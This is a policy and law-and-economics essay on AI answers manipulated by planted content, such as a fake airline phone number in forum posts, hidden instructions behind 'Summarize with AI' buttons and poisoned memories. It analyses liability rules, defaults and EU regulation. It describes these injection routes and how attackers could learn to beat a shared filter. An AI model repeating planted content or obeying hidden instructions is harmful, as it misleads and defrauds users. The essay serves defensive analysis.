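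Generalising from these experiments to the whole population is risky because online studies of AI tend to attract people who already use it a lot. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment on chatbots with hidden incentives, had 1,035 British and American participants with an average age of 42, and 72% of them said they used AI frequently or every day. Pensioners who sign up for paid online studies are probably more at home with computers than most people their age, so the scepticism of older participants may not extend to those who are new to AI. The psychology students who kept following a chatbot that was always wrong show that a good education does not make people immune either.

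The evidence points more to people who trust AI strongly, have little schooling or have no one else to ask than to older people. On health questions, many of them may be young. But none of these studies measured who lost money or health because of planted content, so they can't show whether manipulators already concentrate on these people.

The model may also protect some users less well than others. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested three leading models of the time and found that their answers were less accurate and less truthful for users with weaker English, less education or a home outside the United States. Newer models have replaced these, and the study didn't involve manipulated sources. But if the pattern persists and extends to planted content, a manipulator could harm the least sophisticated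 users most without targeting anyone. A developer could test this by giving a model the same planted page and varying only how the user writes and what personal details he gives.

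## Who should be liable when a manipulated answer causes harm?

The manipulator is often out of reach, even though he is the obvious person to hold liable. Suppose the fraudster behind the false Corvane number takes $500 from each victim and is penalized for one theft in 200. The penalty would have to exceed $100,000 to make the fraud unprofitable, and he probably doesn't have that much. He may also live abroad under a name nobody knows. A company that hides instructions behind a "Summarize with AI" button is easier to find, because the button is on its own website, but its victims rarely learn that they have a reason to complain.

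The remaining candidates for liability are the forum, the platform, the developer and the user. Making one of them liable can compensate victims and give a party with little at stake a reason to invest in protection. A party under strict liability pays for the harm however careful it was, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Varian found that strict liability can work for total-effort problems, but that weakest-link problems need a negligence rule.

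### Charging whoever can act most cheaply

Under total effort, Varian would charge the party with the lowest cost of effort for everything the others lose when the system fails. If party 1 has the lower cost and party 2 would lose *v*₂, party 1's expected payoff becomes

*P**v*₁ − (1 − *P*)*v*₂ − *c*₁*x*₁.

More effort now makes party 1 more likely to receive its own gain and less likely to pay the charge, so it adds effort until (*v*₁ + *v*₂)*P*′ = *c*₁, which is the condition for the best joint outcome.

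In the three-party example, a charge of 25, which is what the platform and the users together stand to lose, makes the developer work until only 2.7% of attacks succeed, instead of 4%. At that point it expects to pay just 0.67 in charges. (Varian's printed formula adds the charge where it should subtract it. Taken literally, it would reward the developer with 25 for every failure, and the developer would let 8% of attacks succeed. His conclusion is right once the sign is corrected.)

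Economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider. If the charge goes to the victims as compensation, the platform and the users get their 15 and 10 whatever happens, so they make no effort. Under total effort, this does no harm because they would make no effort in the best outcome either.

The charge improves the combined result by only 0.2, because the developer already had two-thirds of the total stake. Liability matters more in a case like Corvane's, where users bear nearly all the harm. The next table keeps the costs of effort at 2 for the developer, 3 for the platform and 5 for the users, but gives the users 73 of the total stake of 75 and each company 1.

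| Who pays for the users' losses | Who makes the effort | Attacks that succeed | Combined gains minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Users | 6.8% | 56.5 |
| Developer | Developer | 2.7% | 65.8 |
| Platform | Platform | 4.1% | 62.3 |
| Developer and platform, half each | Developer | 5.3% | 65.1 |

Without liability, only the users lose anything when an attack succeeds, so they protect themselves, even though protection costs them the most. Making the developer liable cuts successful attacks by more than half and the cost of effort by almost half. If a court mistakenly holds the platform liable instead, most of that improvement remains. Splitting liability equally between the two weakens the developer's incentive, and the platform's half adds no protection because the developer already does more than the platform would. The result is still close to the best one, so a lawmaker who can't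 tell which company is the least-cost avoider loses little by holding both liable.

If the law holds the wrong company liable, the companies can also correct this by contract. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, point out that a model's developer and the platform that deploys it are usually both corporations, able to negotiate who bears which risks. If the law holds the platform liable but the developer could prevent the harm for less, the platform can pay the developer to do it. Users have no such contract to negotiate, so whether they bear the loss matters more than which company does.

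### When every party has to be careful

Strict liability backfires when protection is a weakest-link problem. Suppose the developer in the original example must compensate the platform and the users for every failure. The users then get their 10 whether or not attacks succeed, so they stop paying for effort. As a result, every attack succeeds, compared with half in the best equilibrium without liability.

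Varian proposes that a court set a level of due care equal to the effort each party would make in the best joint outcome, which is 2.01 here. If the system fails, only a party that fell short of that level must pay for the others' losses.

Nobody wants to exceed the standard, because extra effort by one party stops no further attacks, and nobody wants to fall short of it either. Suppose the developer and the platform meet the standard and the users stay at 0.69, the effort they would choose without the rule. Half of all attacks then succeed, and each success obliges the users to pay 65. They expect to pay 32.5, which they could avoid with extra effort worth 6.6. The standard also gives all parties the same number to aim for, which the students in the minimum-effort games did not have. Varian suggests that this shared number helps the parties settle on the best equilibrium.

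According to Varian, a negligence rule also works under total effort, and under any other relation between efforts and reliability. But a court has to know which relation applies to set the right standard. Due care is 2.01 for everybody under weakest link, while under total effort it is 3.62 for the developer and zero for the platform and the users.

A court is very unlikely to order a careless passenger to compensate Google. Courts more often reduce what a careless victim can recover, which is a much weaker incentive. Even a user who recovers nothing bears only his own loss, as he would without any liability law, so his effort returns to 0.69.

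The incentive becomes stronger if careful users are sure of being compensated. Suppose the developer must compensate every user who met the standard, even when it was careful itself, and owes nothing to the others. A user who makes an effort of 0.69 and forgoes compensation is left with 1.5. He would do equally well with an effort of 1.69, because he would spend 8.5 and keep the full 10. The law can therefore require an effort of up to 1.69 before users would rather forgo compensation. If it offers the platform the same terms, 18% of attacks succeed and the three parties are left with 44.3, almost as much as the 44.9 in the best outcome.

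### Should a user's carelessness count?

According to Varian, the legal economist Steven Shavell warned that holding only the least-cost avoider liable is correct only in rather special circumstances. Total effort is one of them, because any party's effort can replace any other's. The rule fails when the cheapest way to prevent a harm combines several parties' efforts.

Suppose an answer platform can run an automatic check that costs 5 cents per answer and catches 80% of planted recommendations. In the earlier example of the airline's phone number, the check cuts the expected loss from 50 cents to 10, so checking again isn't worth 25 cents of the user's time. But if the answer names an investment firm and the user might send it $20,000, the expected loss after the platform's check is still $4. Searching a public register of licensed firms for five minutes would cost the user $1.25 in time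 and probably expose most frauds, so both checks are worth making. If the platform had to refund every loss in full, the user would have no financial reason to search the register.

Full compensation can also invite abuse. Varian warns that if the payment is too large, people may want to be injured. He also warns that one system failure could produce many plaintiffs, each seeking as much money as possible.

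There are still good reasons to be lenient. A rule that reduces careless victims' compensation changes behaviour only if people know about it, and few passengers calling an airline will. Warning signs also look much clearer after a fraud than they did to someone in a hurry. And a single standard is harsh on people who find checking unusually hard.

These arguments support counting a victim's carelessness against him only when the loss was large and a quick, specific check would have prevented it. A traveller who lost money by calling a fake number from an AI answer would normally get it back, while an investor who ignored a direct warning from his bank might not.

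Similar proposals appeared for computer viruses. Hahn and Layne-Farrar's *The Law and Economics of Software Security* describes one plan to divide liability between software developers and users, and another to reduce a developer's liability if it corrects the flaw afterwards. The second would suit answer platforms, which can stop showing a false number within hours of a complaint. Hahn and Layne-Farrar, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, were sceptical of broad intervention. They argued that some users, particularly businesses, already had strong incentives to take precautions, and that governments should first collect better data on the damage. The first argument doesn't help the Corvane passenger much, but the lack of data is as serious for manipulated answers as it was for viruses.

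### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective software, but its rules don't cover the most common loss from planted phone numbers. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria was late, and that five days before the deadline its government had not yet put a bill to parliament.

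*Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and covers free products if a business supplies them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The company whose name is on an assistant is liable as its manufacturer, and a separate company that supplied a defective model can be liable too. The victim can claim full compensation from either company, and the two can then divide the cost between themselves.

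Several provisions fit manipulation well:

- A company's liability does not shrink because a third party helped to cause the harm, for instance by exploiting a security weakness. An answer platform could not point to an untraceable manipulator and pay less.
- A company remains liable for defects that arise after launch while it can still update the software, and this includes failing to supply an update needed for safety.
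- Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line saying that the assistant may make mistakes would not be a sufficient defence.
- A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was at fault. But the directive also expects manufacturers to allow for predictable human behaviour, such as a lack of concentration.

Victims also get help proving their case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the victim needs to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. This would help someone who can't reconstruct which pages an assistant read months ago.

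The Corvane passenger would still get nothing under the directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents that act on a customer's behalf, and notes that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its own agent causes. Someone whose liver was damaged by a supplement that planted posts recommended would have a better case under the directive.

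Even he would face a difficulty, because information is not a product under the directive. The platform could argue that it supplied a working program and that only the information was wrong, as it might be in an e-book. The victim could reply that an assistant that repeats a stranger's advertisement as medical advice is itself unsafe. It is unclear which argument a court would accept. The same exclusion probably protects the forum, which supplied only information.

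To recover lost money, a European victim has to rely on other national laws, which generally require proof that somebody was at fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said that the EU's AI Act was enough. Interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI product.

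### Whose words are they?

Most prominent lawsuits over false AI answers concern defamation, so the plaintiffs are people the answers describe rather than people who relied on them. Manipulation can cause this kind of harm too, for example if a rival plants posts claiming that Corvane's pilots fly drunk and an AI repeats the claim.

A Munich court ruled in 2026 that Google's AI summaries are the company's own words, making Google liable for false claims in them. Stanciuc's *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (2026) notes that the decision could affect every AI answer engine if it holds. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

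In the United States, the same question arises under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which does not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It protects the forum from most claims over what its members post. Whether it protects an answer platform is disputed, because a language model composes new sentences, and a company that helps create information, even in part, cannot claim that it came entirely from others.

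Liability is harder to assign for manipulated answers than for hallucinations. If a model repeats a planted accusation, the platform can argue that it merely passed on information from somebody else, which it can't argue if the model invented the accusation. The platform may therefore have a better defence when it has let a manipulator through, and that would weaken its incentive to prevent harm in exactly the cases where source filtering could help. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the model only quoted the planted post or presented the claim as fact in its own words.

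Even without Section 230, plaintiffs have to prove their case. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in 2025 against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer did not believe it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that the chatbot could be wrong. Such warnings would count for less under the European directive.

The activist Robby Starbuck has got further with a suit over false statements by Google's AI. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Google tried and failed to end the case in July 2026. American public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory for proving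 this, which is that the chatbot's own output allegedly revealed its maker's actual malice.

A platform usually doesn't know about a planted claim until somebody complains. When the claim is about a public figure, the actual-malice test therefore gives the platform a reason to respond to complaints, but little reason to look for planted content beforehand. Like the strategy of waiting to see where attackers strike, relying on complaints fails when nobody notices the harm.

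### Dividing the fault

A victim who wins in court may still collect very little, depending on how the law treats parties who can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues describe several rules that American states use. Suppose a user suffers a $100,000 injury after taking a supplement that planted posts recommended. A jury assigns 90% of the fault to the vendor who planted the posts, 5% to the answer platform and 5% to the user, but the vendor has disappeared.

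| Rule | The user collects |
|---|---|
| The platform pays only its own share | $5,000 |
| The platform and the user divide the vendor's share in proportion to their own | $50,000 |
| The platform pays everything except the user's share (joint and several liability) | $95,000 |
| A victim with any fault gets nothing (contributory negligence) | $0 |

The jury's view of the facts is the same in every row. Under the first rule, the worse the missing vendor looks, the less the platform pays, so the platform has hardly any reason to keep him out. Joint and several liability gives it a strong reason, though it can seem unfair to make a company pay $95,000 for 5% of the fault. States also differ on whether a jury may weigh deliberate wrongdoing against carelessness.

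A new Colorado law covers how developers and deployers share liability for automated tools that influence important decisions about people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 14 May 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Mondaq explains that if a decision influenced by such a tool leads to a claim under the state's discrimination laws, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each was to blame. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended, and the law adds no new joint liability.

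The new law doesn't cover planted phone numbers or supplements, but it shows what one legislature considered fair. Holding each company liable for its own fault makes sense if a court can tell what each should have done. But Davis Polk notes that the law omits its predecessor's duty of reasonable care. Varian's negligence rule depends on such a standard. The law also voids contracts in which one company promises to cover another's liability for that other company's discriminatory use of these tools. Extending that rule to manipulated answers would make it harder for companies to shift the risk to whichever of them could reduce it most cheaply.

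### How mock jurors assign blame

Juries set the percentages of fault, and people sometimes blame the software itself. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame when the law doesn't allow software to be at fault. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

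In the first round, 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks blamed the AI in at least one case. They blamed it more often in the two cases where the deployer had contributed to the harm. One participant wrote that the company wasn't directly involved in the deletion, as though the AI had acted on its own.

Who should bear the AI's share of the blame is a matter of judgement. Suppose a juror assigns 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer is liable for its AI as an employer is for an employee, its share rises to 55% and the others stay the same. If the juror instead scales up the other three shares in proportion, the victim bears 12%, the deployer 47% and the user 41%. One participant started with these four shares but ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user, so the deployer's share fell even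 though the participant had initially put part of the blame on its AI.

Among the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, blame moved to the victim or the user in 73% when measured against the employer's rule and 27% when measured against proportional scaling. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors are hard on victims and users, because courts commonly use proportional scaling when a party can't pay. It may still be too high, because some people change their numbers whenever they are asked twice, and the experiment had no group that divided the fault twice without the new instruction.

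In a third round, participants learned how their percentages would affect the payout. Some saw rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim with at least half the fault. Only 3.9% of judgements under these rules crossed a threshold, compared with 2.3% among participants who hadn't seen the rules. One participant reduced the victim's share from 50% to 49%, the kind of change jurors might make to get the result they want. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could introduce joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of AI without prompting juries to invent fault.

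None of the four cases involved planted content. When an assistant repeats a planted false phone number, the user is also the victim, so any blame shifted from the AI to the user reduces the victim's compensation. Joint liability can't restore that money, because it makes defendants cover one another's shares but not the victim's own.

### Britain's rule for payment fraud

Since October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to reimburse people whom fraudsters tricked into sending money by bank transfer, generally even if they were careless. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half, up to a total of £85,000. A bank may deduct up to £100 and may refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by recklessly ignoring a specific warning. It may do neither if the customer's vulnerability made the fraud harder to resist.

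The even split resembles the last row of the table on who pays for users' losses. It meant the regulator didn't have to determine which bank could have stopped each fraud more cheaply. Receiving banks, which used to lose little when a fraudster opened an account with them, now have a reason to look for such accounts. The small deduction gives most customers some reason to be careful and sets a clear limit on what they can lose.

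Lawmakers could apply the same terms to manipulated answers, with the platform and the developer in place of the two banks. Proof would be harder, because a bank transfer leaves a record of the amount, the time and both accounts, while a user may have no copy of the answer that misled them. A biased recommendation also causes no loss that shows on a bank statement. The approach therefore suits false phone numbers and fake investment firms better than hidden advertising.

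The British rule also imposes no obligation on the forum, the platform or the developer. If the Corvane fraudster had persuaded the passenger to make a transfer between British accounts, two banks would have shared the refund, though neither had any influence over what the assistant told him.

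## What should defaults and minimum standards require?

Defaults and minimum standards act before anyone gets hurt, whereas liability works through the threat of having to pay later. A default is what a product does unless the user changes a setting, and a minimum standard is a level of protection that a law or contract demands. For example, an assistant could take airlines' phone numbers only from the airlines' own websites unless the user asks for other sources. A law could require every assistant to do the same.

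### Who does the work under each rule

Defaults help most when protection is a weakest-link problem. In the three-party example, the users made an effort of only 0.69, so the platform and the developer stopped there too, and half of all attacks succeeded. Suppose the platform takes over the users' task with an automatic check, which costs it 3 per unit of effort instead of the 5 that users pay. The platform now pays 6 per unit, 3 for its own task and 3 for the users'. Its stake is 15, so it stops adding effort when attacks succeed 6/15 = 40% of the time.

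The users gain 4.5 and the developer gains 4.6, but the platform loses 1.9, so it wouldn't introduce the check voluntarily. A law could require it, or the developer could pay for it. The best level for all three together would let only 10.7% of attacks succeed, though the platform would then barely break even.

Under total effort, a default may save money without making anyone safer. In the example where users bear nearly all the harm, they make an effort of 2.68 on their own, and 6.8% of attacks succeed. If the platform must supply 1.5, users cut their own effort to 1.18. The same share of attacks succeeds, but the total cost of effort falls from 13.4 to 10.4. However, real users check much less than this calculation assumes. If they do nothing, the same default cuts successful attacks from 100% to 22%.

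Under best shot, a default is useful only if it beats the best defence that already exists.

### Google's automatic enrolment

Ordinary computer security shows how much a default can achieve. Two-step verification asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on the user's phone. Google had encouraged people to use it for years (Fortune, 2021), but in 2018 a Google engineer said that fewer than 10% of active Gmail accounts did. In 2021, Google began to turn it on automatically.

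By February 2022, Google had enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification by default. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that attackers took over 50% fewer accounts among those users. On the scale used earlier for layers, that adds 0.69 units of effort to every enrolled account, including those whose owners had ignored years of advice.

Kim, who was Google's director of account security, doesn't explain how the company calculated the figure. The wording suggests a comparison of the same accounts before and after enrolment, whereas SC Magazine describes a comparison with accounts that Google hadn't enrolled. The difference matters if attackers switched to accounts that weren't enrolled. Suppose two equal groups of users each lose 100 accounts a year, and Google then enrols one group. If the enrolled group now loses 50 and the other still loses 100, the default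 has prevented a quarter of all thefts. If the enrolled group loses 67 and the other loses 133, enrolled accounts are again half as likely to be stolen as the others, but the default hasn't reduced the total number of thefts.

Google was stricter with people who publish. It required more than 2 million YouTube creators to use two-step verification or lose access to their channels. A stolen channel can mislead a large audience, so this rule protects viewers as well as the owner. A forum could likewise require stricter security for accounts whose posts AI assistants often cite than for accounts that hardly anyone reads.

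### Defaults in AI products

AI companies already use several defaults that affect manipulation, though they change their products often.

**Sources on health and money.** According to Google's guidance for website owners, its search systems give extra weight to signs of trustworthiness on topics that could affect people's health, finances or safety. This makes it harder for a planted post to reach an answer, but not impossible. A stricter default would take certain facts only from approved sources, such as a medicine's dose from a health authority or an investment firm's licence from the public register.

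Assistants that search the web usually show links, but few users open them, and the link for Corvane's false number leads to the post that contains it. A more useful default would describe the source in the answer itself: "This number comes from a forum post by a new member."

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users view and delete its memories or turn the feature off. These controls help only users who suspect tampering. Asking users to confirm before ChatGPT stores anything from a link would protect everyone else too.

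**Actions.** When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said the agent would ask permission before consequential steps such as purchases. A month later, Anthropic introduced a browser extension for its assistant Claude that asked before buying, publishing or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked the extension from financial websites at first, so protection on those sites didn't depend on the user being careful.

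### What strict defaults cost

Every restriction on sources also removes genuine information. When Zhang and colleagues blocked user-generated pages, they found little loss in graded quality, but they did not measure the value of first-hand experience. AI answers cite these pages often. Zhang and colleagues point to an industry analysis of over 4 billion citations, in which Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, Google's AI summaries and Perplexity, and to research which found that about 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions were to user-generated content. Without those pages, answers to political questions would rely more on governments, parties and news organisations. That might benefit a manipulator who owns a respectable-looking news site.

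Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on the question. In the earlier example, the expected loss from a planted phone number was 50 cents per question. If a directory of verified numbers stops 80% of these losses, it saves 40 cents per question. Suppose 5% of users then get no number because the company they want isn't listed, and each spends five minutes looking for the number. At $15 an hour, that time costs an average of about 6 cents per question, so the directory is clearly worthwhile.

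For restaurants, the expected loss was 20 cents, so an equally effective restriction saves 16. But if the assistant can't read diners' reviews, and one user in three gets a recommendation worth $1 less to him as a result, the restriction costs an average of 33 cents. These numbers are invented, but the contrast should hold more widely. Strict source rules suit questions with one correct answer and an obvious authority, and do more harm when the user wants strangers' opinions. Even for phone numbers, the rule needs an exception for small firms. If a plumber has no website, his number may be impossible to verify, and an assistant that gives it with a warning is more useful than one that gives no number.

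Reading confirmation requests takes time. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times a year and one of the requests results from manipulation. Reading each request properly takes ten seconds, so reading them all takes nearly three hours, or about $42 of the user's time. If the manipulated request would cost him $30, he is right to click "approve" without reading, and asking for confirmation by default protects nobody. If the agent asks only about payments to new recipients, there might be 20 requests a year, and reading them all would take 83 cents' worth of his time.

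The request also has to contain information the user can judge. A passenger who sees "Pay Corvane $300?" will approve because he believes he is dealing with Corvane. He might hesitate if the request showed that the account details came from a stranger's post and did not match those on the airline's website.

### A standard that lowers safety

A weak safety law can make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for customers. For AI answers, the specialist would be a platform that licenses another company's model.

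The developer first brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist then adds more. Each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further increase costs more than the last. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

Suppose that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies split equally. If the developer adds *a* and the specialist adds *b*, safety is *a* + *b* and the payoffs are

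developer: (*a* + *b*) − *a*²

specialist: (*a* + *b*) − *b*².

Adding a little more safety brings each company 1 per unit and costs it, per unit, twice the amount it already adds. Each company therefore stops at 0.5, where the gain equals the cost. Safety is then 1.0, and each company earns 0.75.

A regulator now requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety of at least 0.9. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule lowers its safety to 0.9 because the developer can now add nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 0.9 alone. The specialist is left with 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, which is still better than leaving the market, while the developer earns 0.9 for no work.

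| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Final product 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| Final product 1.1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.097 | 0 |
| Developer's model 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.748 | 0.800 |
| Developer's model 0.55, final product 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.798 | 0.798 |

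In this example, a safety requirement that applies only to the final product changes nothing if it is below 0.75, because the developer would be worse off relying on it. A requirement between 0.75 and 1.0 lowers safety to the required level. A requirement above 1.0 raises safety, but the developer does just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit.

With requirements on both companies, safety rises to 1.1 and both earn more than they did without regulation. They couldn't have achieved this with a promise, because once the developer has added 0.55, the specialist does slightly better by adding 0.5 than by keeping its word. The specialist's incentive to break its promise grows with the size of the improvement. The best pair of requirements is 1 for the developer's model and 2 for the final product, which gives each company a payoff of 1. If only the developer had to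 meet its requirement, the specialist would add 0.5 and earn 1.25, leaving the developer with 0.5. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

The example holds the revenue split fixed, whereas in the paper the companies bargain over it after they learn the rules. A specialist that expected to earn only 0.09 would presumably demand a larger share. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed split that gives both companies some revenue, some weak requirement on the specialist backfires. The effect also appears in their simulations of several kinds of bargaining, though the range of harmful requirements is narrower when the specialist keeps more of the revenue.

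In a second version of the model, the companies can invest in both performance and safety. When only the specialist faces a safety requirement, the developer tends to invest in performance alone. For example, an AI developer might make its model more fluent and leave each platform to deal with planted posts.

Weak requirements don't backfire in Tsoy's model of competing firms, so the effect depends on how the companies share revenue and work. Laufer and colleagues' model also has no attacker, and its regulator can measure safety exactly. Still, the example is a reason to be suspicious of a standard that platforms already meet, and to set requirements for the developer at the same time.

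### Measuring a minimum

A requirement of 1.1 has no meaning until someone defines the unit. For planted phone numbers, a regulator could give an assistant search results that include false numbers and count how often the assistant repeats them. Zhang and colleagues' simulation shows that testers can do this without posting anything online.

Such a test should cover the finished product, because the same polished posts may get past several layers. A second test could give the planted text directly to the developer's model, bypassing the platform's filter. The two tests would match the two requirements in the last row of the table. Both would need new posts each time, because companies might otherwise learn to recognise the old ones without getting better at rejecting others.

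### What European law requires in December 2026

Two European Union laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), bear on manipulated answers. Neither sets a measurable minimum of this kind.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act sets the most explicit duty. High-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses, and their makers must take appropriate measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. But the EU has postponed this duty through a change that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review reports that stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027. AI inside products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

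An ordinary assistant that answers a question about an airline probably isn't a high-risk system. Even if it were, lawyers could dispute whether a forum member who writes an ordinary post is an "unauthorised" party exploiting a weakness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in both this article and the one covering general-purpose models.

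That second article, the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, has applied since 2 August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. They must carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. The last duty does nothing to stop the Corvane fraudster, who never tampers with the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's code of practice always requires these developers to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. That risk mainly concerns models that manipulate people, though, rather than models that someone has manipulated into repeating a planted sentence.

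The DSA comes closer to the problem because it covers both answer platforms and publishing sites. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). These services must assess and reduce systemic risks. The legal text, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires them to consider how "intentional manipulation of their service", including inauthentic use, affects those risks.

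The European Audiovisual Observatory's earlier list of services designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA) includes Google Search, Bing, Wikipedia and YouTube. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT, the latter as a search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, both have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, although the DSA's general rules already apply to them.

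| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resist attempts to alter a system's outputs (AI Act, Article 15) | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Test models and reduce systemic risks (AI Act, Article 55) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, including the effects of manipulation (DSA) | Google Search, Bing, Wikipedia, YouTube | Applies |
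| The same DSA duty | ChatGPT and Reddit | Due by January 2027 |

The DSA's reach into the AI products themselves is less clear. According to Agence Europe, the Commission has said that the law could cover large AI models built into a service it has already designated. That would seem to include the AI summaries in Google Search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT often answers without searching. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a related system, and that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. If they are right, planted training data could matter under the DSA as well as planted pages.

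The DSA's categories of systemic risk include illegal content, public health and elections, so a campaign of fake support numbers or dangerous supplement advice could qualify, but thirty flattering posts about a hotel probably wouldn't. The strictest rules also don't apply to small travel forums, so the law covers the sites that assistants cite most but doesn't solve the weakest-link problem among the rest.

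The DSA may help most by giving researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers can request data from designated services to study systemic risks. Others, including researchers at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. Once these rules cover both ChatGPT and Reddit, researchers could try to connect a Reddit account's history with citations in ChatGPT.

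### One defence for attackers to study

If every assistant uses the same filter, a manipulator who learns to get past it can reach everyone's users. Suppose beating a filter takes $5,000 of work and a successful campaign earns $1,000 per platform. If ten platforms each use a different filter, none is worth attacking, but if they all share one, the same $5,000 of work earns $10,000. The shared filter would deter the manipulator only if beating it cost more than $10,000.

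This objection is strongest against defences based on how a text reads, because a manipulator can keep rewriting his post until it passes. It is weaker against a check on where information comes from. A fraudster gains little from knowing that assistants take Corvane's number from Corvane's website, because he still has to break into that website or persuade the keeper of a directory to accept a false entry. The security of these few sources therefore becomes much more important. Two-step verification was no secret either, and attackers could study it on the 150 million accounts where they faced it.

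Without a common standard, some of the ten filters may also be weak. If three of them cost only $200 each to beat, the fraudster attacks those three and makes $2,400. A minimum standard would remove this kind of variety, which comes from neglect. Today's products are also less varied than the number of brands suggests, since several can use the same model or search engine.

A shared default still has to be strong enough to stop the attack. Under the weakest-target rule, users with equal protection all tie for weakest, so an inadequate default exposes them all. A standard can reduce this danger by specifying the required result and letting platforms choose the method. To meet a limit on false phone numbers, one platform might use a directory, another might check the company's website each time, and a third might decline to give numbers it can't confirm.
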